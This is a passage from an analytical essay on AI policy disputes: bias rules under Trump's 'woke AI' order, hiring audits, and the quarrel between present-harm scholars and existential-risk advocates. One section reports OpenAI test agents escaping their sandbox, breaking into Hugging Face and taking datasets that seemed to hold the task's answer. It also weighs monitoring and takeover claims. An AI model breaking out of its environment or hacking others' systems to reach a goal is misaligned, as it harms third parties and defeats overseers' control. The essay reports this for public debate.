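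Salvaggio is right that someone always chooses, but it does not follow that all choices are equally slanted. If they were, the scholars would have no reason to ask companies for less biased systems either. *Gender Shades* depended on the idea that some programs are measurably worse than others. Trump's order also does not require perfect neutrality, because it forbids only partisan judgments that developers intentionally build in and hide from the user.

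The argument is more effective against the government's claim to be a neutral judge. Every concept the White House lists as an example of DEI belongs to the left, and some concern questions of fact. Researchers can test whether employers treat applicants unequally by race, as economists did in a 2004 résumé experiment. The list also includes intersectionality, and *Gender Shades* is an intersectional study because it counted errors for combinations of sex and skin type. A model that reported the study's results would follow the truth-seeking principle, but an official could argue that it was promoting DEI. The budget office made that less likely when it dropped the phrase from its guidance, but Trump's order still contains it.

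Grok is a test of whether the government applies the standard evenly. Hickok (2026) reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that a coalition of civil society groups told the budget office that Grok violated the order. The groups cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But by March 2026 the administration had taken no action against Grok and was expanding its use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people.

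Hickok's own organization was among those that complained. The delay may also have an innocent explanation, since xAI signed its contract in September 2025, before the guidance existed, and agencies have to revise old contracts only "to the extent practicable". The episode is therefore weak evidence of favoritism, but better evidence for Hickok's main criticism that the standard has little force when vendors evaluate themselves and most leading developers already have contracts.

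### Whether bias mitigation is itself bias

Trump's best example of "woke AI" is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. He did not name it, but Salvaggio takes it to be Google's Gemini, which also drew Nazi soldiers as Black or Asian in 2024. The model produced these pictures because it had been instructed to show diverse people. Salvaggio blames poor testing and an overcorrection of biased data, and denies that DEI was responsible. His argument is only half convincing, because better testing would have caught the mistake, but the model was given the instruction for the sake of diversity.

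A better answer from the scholars' side is that leaving a model alone can also produce false pictures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that more than 90% of AI-generated images of judges showed men, although 34% of real judges in the United States are women. Unlike a picture of George Washington, a picture of "a judge" has no single correct race or sex. A developer has to decide whether the judges should match the training data, the real profession or the population, and the choice affects how often women appear. Trump's order offers no way to choose. Its leading example is also odd, because it is an image generator and the order applies directly only to language models. The budget office does, however, tell agencies to use the guidance for image tools where practicable.

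EFF argues that biased models "are just worse models" and that reducing bias makes them more accurate. Companies did make their face software more accurate when they fixed it after *Gender Shades*. But in hiring, selecting two groups at the same rate can lead to more mistakes if one group has a larger share of qualified applicants.

This conflict worries Padfield, of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a free-market group. *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact* supports the July 2025 order but argues that it misses the main way ideology gets into AI. Padfield thinks disparate impact pushes developers to adjust a program until its results are equal, "regardless of merit", and so to build racial preferences into the code.

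Padfield overstates what the law demands, since an employer can defend unequal results by justifying the practice behind them. But Padfield has a point about incentives, because a cautious company may find it cheaper to equalize its results than to defend its criteria in court. Correcting the records used to define "qualified" makes the program more accurate when those records reflect past discrimination. If the gap in qualifications is real, however, selecting groups at equal rates is a moral decision to offset it, which EFF's argument about accuracy can't justify.

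EFF accepts that the government may choose which models to buy, but it also predicted that companies would weaken their bias mitigation for everyone to win federal contracts. The hiring audits of 2026 show little sign of this so far. GPT-5.4-mini, released eight months after the order, and the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested treated the groups nearly equally. But those audits signaled race mainly through names, and companies might have weakened their protections in ways that such tests don't detect.

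### Answers and decisions

The remaining argument is that the label directs attention to the wrong problem. Montoya-Boyer's examples of harm were all decisions: worse health care, refused home loans and qualified people turned away from jobs. Trump's examples in the July 2025 order were two image requests and a chatbot's opinion on whether to "misgender" someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order also leaves out most of the older software that makes or informs decisions about people. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, scores patients' health risks with a fairly simple statistical formula, not a language model.

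Supporters could reply that a government can deal with both problems, and that the April 2025 instructions still cover such systems. Both replies are fair, and it is hard to prove that a label has distracted officials from anything. The rules themselves are stronger evidence. Within a year the administration had dropped the group-by-group test, rejected disparate impact and begun a campaign against state laws on algorithmic discrimination, while its new checks were about model outputs.

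Those checks would also do little for white and male job applicants, who are among the people Trump says DEI harms. Language models disadvantaged these applicants in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Such discrimination can arise without anyone building it in intentionally, and paired prompts about politics would probably miss it. An agency that compared decisions across groups, as the 2024 instructions required, would be more likely to notice if its software was turning away white men.

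Outsiders can't easily do the checking instead. At the start of 2025 the government listed 2,133 uses of AI outside the military and intelligence agencies. Hickok reports that the administration removed this information from its AI website soon after Trump took office, and later kept the rule that agencies must publish their uses every year but missed its own deadline in November 2025. Some agencies had posted new lists by March 2026, but the combined list was still incomplete.

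## Their case against putting existential risk first

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" they asked (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had warned about advanced AI since 2015, organized the letter. The research cited in the letter included "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Gebru's exit from Google.

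Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed first. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..." The four wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices, according to DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, and they blamed present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

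The dispute returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Three other company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On September 17, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney complained in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) that policymakers "who should know better" were falling for a story that served the technology companies.

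### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harm

Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of an apocalypse encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons as well.

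Buolamwini makes a more limited claim than Bender and Hanna, who think there is little or no evidence for the catastrophes people warn about. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book, Buolamwini (2023) says she does not believe that AI systems "by themselves pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents". She points out that self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians can already kill. In a passage that AIPressRoom reprinted, she objects to playing down such harms in favor of hypothetical ones because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This point about priorities could be right even if the danger is real. She adds that she is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems", and she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. She also says that companies that fear their own tools could decline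 to release them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The February and June samples were American, and half of the May sample was British. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those effects were within ten years, or how significant they would be.

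If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The differences were:

| Rating of present harms | Sample | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | February, 3,000 people | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | June, 4,800 people | +0.12 | 0.22 |
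| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May, 3,000 people | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The values here are adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Only one of the seven differences meets that standard, and it is an increase in concern. The fall in concern in May narrowly misses it and did not recur in the larger June sample. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but respondents still considered present harms more likely.

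*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. Reading five headlines is also little exposure compared with the coverage of autumn 2026.

Still, other evidence about the public supports the same conclusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Such a weak message is unlikely to crowd out the others. The result also supports the scholars' preference for campaigning on present harms, a tactic that even someone who fears extinction might adopt.

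Buolamwini's claim was about money and lawmakers' time, which neither study measured. Officials have spent time on extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the panel as a descent into "doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*.

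It is harder to show that this time was taken from work on discrimination. The Biden order dealt with both subjects, and Trump revoked its provisions on both together. That counts against a simple trade-off in Washington, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show whether research funding shifted from one subject to the other. Answering that would require comparing research budgets from before and after extinction became a popular subject.

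Some remedies also serve both causes. A reply in TIME points out that audits have already exposed bias in face recognition and could later catch AI systems "subverting human control". Audits in general can do both, but an auditor who spends a month testing whether a model can hack a bank can't use that month to check the bank's loan decisions.

### Who is to blame when agents break out

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack. Hundreds of them got out of the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. News reports described the agents as having gone rogue.

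Khlaaf, who once worked at OpenAI, told PBS (2026) that this was the wrong story. By her account, OpenAI gave the agents an impossible task and the tools for an attack, put them in an insecure environment and did not monitor them. The agents accessed five datasets at Hugging Face, probably because these seemed to contain the solution. She said OpenAI admitted in its report that it had not taken minimum precautions and that monitoring would easily have caught the problem. In her view, talk of scheming machines absolves the company while making its products look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". She said a lone researcher whose program had escaped and attacked other people's computers would be in a lot of trouble.

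Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, drew the opposite lesson. He told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals they can "actively go out and pursue in the world", and called the incident a "canary in the coal mine".

Khlaaf makes the stronger argument about responsibility, and OpenAI itself said the incident "should never have occurred". But finding out who was negligent does not settle whether such systems are hard to control. Khlaaf herself says that OpenAI did not want its agents to hack Hugging Face. People who fear a loss of control need only assume that a system trained to reach a goal may do so by harmful means its makers did not intend, not that it is conscious or malicious. Khlaaf's account of the training and incentives describes well how that happens.

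Khlaaf agrees that people could build AI with a runaway, catastrophic effect, as they did with the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, but says the cause would be negligence, not the machine's intelligence. She disagrees about how close such a catastrophe is. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf replied that METR had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and should have said that the evidence was insufficient.

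That objection to Cotra's percentage is fair, but the same lack of evidence weakens Khlaaf's suggestion that the agents were imitating hackers' message boards from the early 2000s. She said a true investigation would have to find out what data OpenAI had trained the agents on.

The two sides are closer on remedies. Khlaaf wants compulsory government audits like those in aviation and nuclear power, by auditors the company does not choose. She said in September 2026 that she had never seen an AI company or safety lab propose regulation at the nuclear level. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Khlaaf would go further and stop companies from building harmful capabilities at all.

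### Marketing and regulatory capture

Gebru doubts the motives behind the warnings. In her October interview with Democracy Now!, she said that technology leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing how unreliable those systems were. She told Duran in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to intensify such talk because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defense contracts. Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, and therefore valuable to investors and buyers.

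Fear can also help a company influence its regulators. If officials believe that only a few companies understand the danger, they will ask those companies to help write the rules. The companies can then propose standards they already meet and smaller rivals can't afford, or lobby to regulate themselves, which Gebru called regulatory capture after the White House ceremony in September.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture," according to Axios. Sacks used the charge to oppose new rules, while Gebru uses it to demand that companies answer to the law, so a rule can't be judged by the charge alone. More useful questions are who would pay for the rule, who would choose the auditors, and whether people could still sue. Voluntary standards signed by the companies they cover fit Gebru's description well. A government veto over training runs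 fits it less well, although a large company could still gain from one if the paperwork kept competitors out.

Events since Gebru's November interview give her argument mixed support. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest share offering on record. Its warnings had not frightened investors away, though this does not show that the warnings raised the price. But Gebru had also told Duran that the companies were using the danger as "an excuse not to IPO", and in Anthropic's case that was wrong.

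Other people without a product to sell give warnings like Soares's. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former AI company insiders gave the New York City Council that estimate on October 5, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was. Executives' motives are a good reason to check what they say, but the same claim still needs an answer when it comes from people with different motives.

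### TESCREAL and eugenics

Gebru and Torres explained their acronym in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event about the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The letters stand for seven overlapping ideologies:

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically enhance the human body and mind |
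| Extropianism | The first organized form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | An AI that improves itself could quickly leave human intelligence far behind |
| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should colonize space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason as well as possible |
| Effective altruism | People should use data to do the most good with their money |
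| Longtermism | The interests of the vast number of possible future people should weigh heavily in decisions now |

The link to eugenics is transhumanism. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. According to Torres, some of them then asked why they should stop at the best possible human, and developed the idea of a superior "post-human" species. Genetic engineering and AI later offered faster ways to create one. Gebru said she was surprised by how direct the connection was, since Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who wanted "transhuman AGI", co-edited an early book on AGI. Torres, a former longtermist, added that leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres called a noted racist.

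Torres also blames these believers for the danger they now warn about. "They hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing," Torres said in PopSci's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, and billionaires then paid companies to build it.

None of this shows that the danger isn't real. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, yet researchers still use significance tests to detect racial bias in hiring. Torres also says the movement contains both "doomers" and accelerationists, who share a vision of the future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Their shared ideology therefore can't be used to determine which group is right about the risk.

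The origin of a belief matters more when there is little other evidence to judge it by. Agreement among a hundred forecasters who learned to think about AI in the same circle is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view separately. A belief's origin also affects what people count as a catastrophe. Torres says the philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined existential risk in terms of transhumanism. Under such a definition, a humanity that survived and prospered but never became post-human might count as a failure, and few voters would agree with that.

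Gebru's objection is most persuasive against one argument, which she says someone explained to her more than a decade ago. The person said that even a minuscule chance of AI destroying humanity should outrank everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Suppose, to invent a number, that there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10<sup>10</sup> lives on average, more than the number of people now alive, so no present injustice could outweigh it. Anyone who distrusts this calculation has good reason to reject the priority it supports.

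But many people who worry about AI don't rely on the sum. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the expected loss among the 8 billion people already alive is 800 million lives. The dispute is then about whether 10% is a reasonable estimate, which the history of transhumanism can't settle. Torres also considers AI dangerous, and in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) accuses the companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent.

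### Whether the systems are too unreliable to be a threat

The scholars also doubt that the systems can do what people fear. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability, without understanding them. Gebru spoke of "faulty, unreliable systems" in October 2026, and told Duran that she keeps having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". In September Bender and colleagues repeated a passage from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin" and even "nonexistent".

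By late 2026 the general claim that AI systems were incapable was no longer tenable. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

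AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had not. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). A model can't copy a new proof from its training text, and a computer checks the proof's logic regardless of how fluently it is written.

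Unreliability remains a serious problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). If a model with that rate knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions, it would answer about 24 of the rest wrongly and decline to answer the other 16. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and just 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so language models don't have to guess frequently.

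These findings are compatible because reliability matters more for some uses than for others. A system that succeeds half the time is unfit to decide who receives housing benefit, since each applicant gets one decision. A hacker can keep trying, and five independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>). OpenAI had hundreds of agents running. Unreliability can itself be dangerous, as Khlaaf's comparison with Chernobyl implies.

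The evidence of 2026 therefore refutes the argument that these systems are too weak to cause a disaster. It is also wrong to call the evidence for the early steps of the feared scenario "nonexistent", because agents have left a test environment, exchanged messages and attacked another company's systems. It is still defensible to call the evidence "thin" for the later steps, in which AI systems permanently keep control away from people or kill them. Proving theorems and finishing software tasks are not evidence of that, and Khlaaf notes that an operation like the July one costs millions of dollars in computing, which limits who could repeat it. The scholars' warning about using such systems to make decisions about people also still holds.

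### Distrusting the companies and fearing the technology

Some critics of the AI industry accept most of the case against the companies and still take extinction seriously. In *Obsolete*, a book about the industry's "trillion-dollar race to replace us", Garrison Lovely rejects the choice between an existing harm and an existential threat as one of several "false binaries". Lovely's September 2026 Guardian article was headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". Vox titled its interview with Lovely "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other".

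Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare, took a similar view the same month in *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," said the group's director, Evan Greer, but she thought people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She asked Congress for strict rules that would hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevent more, and wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected.

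Greer's position is an effective reply to Gebru because it concedes the point about motives. If executives exaggerate to attract investors and win favorable rules, the sensible response is to look for better witnesses and write stricter rules, which doesn't require denying the danger. People who fear AI still disagree about remedies. Greer wants rules that don't undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and run. A shutdown like the one in Lovely's headline would be hard to enforce against models already on thousands of private computers.
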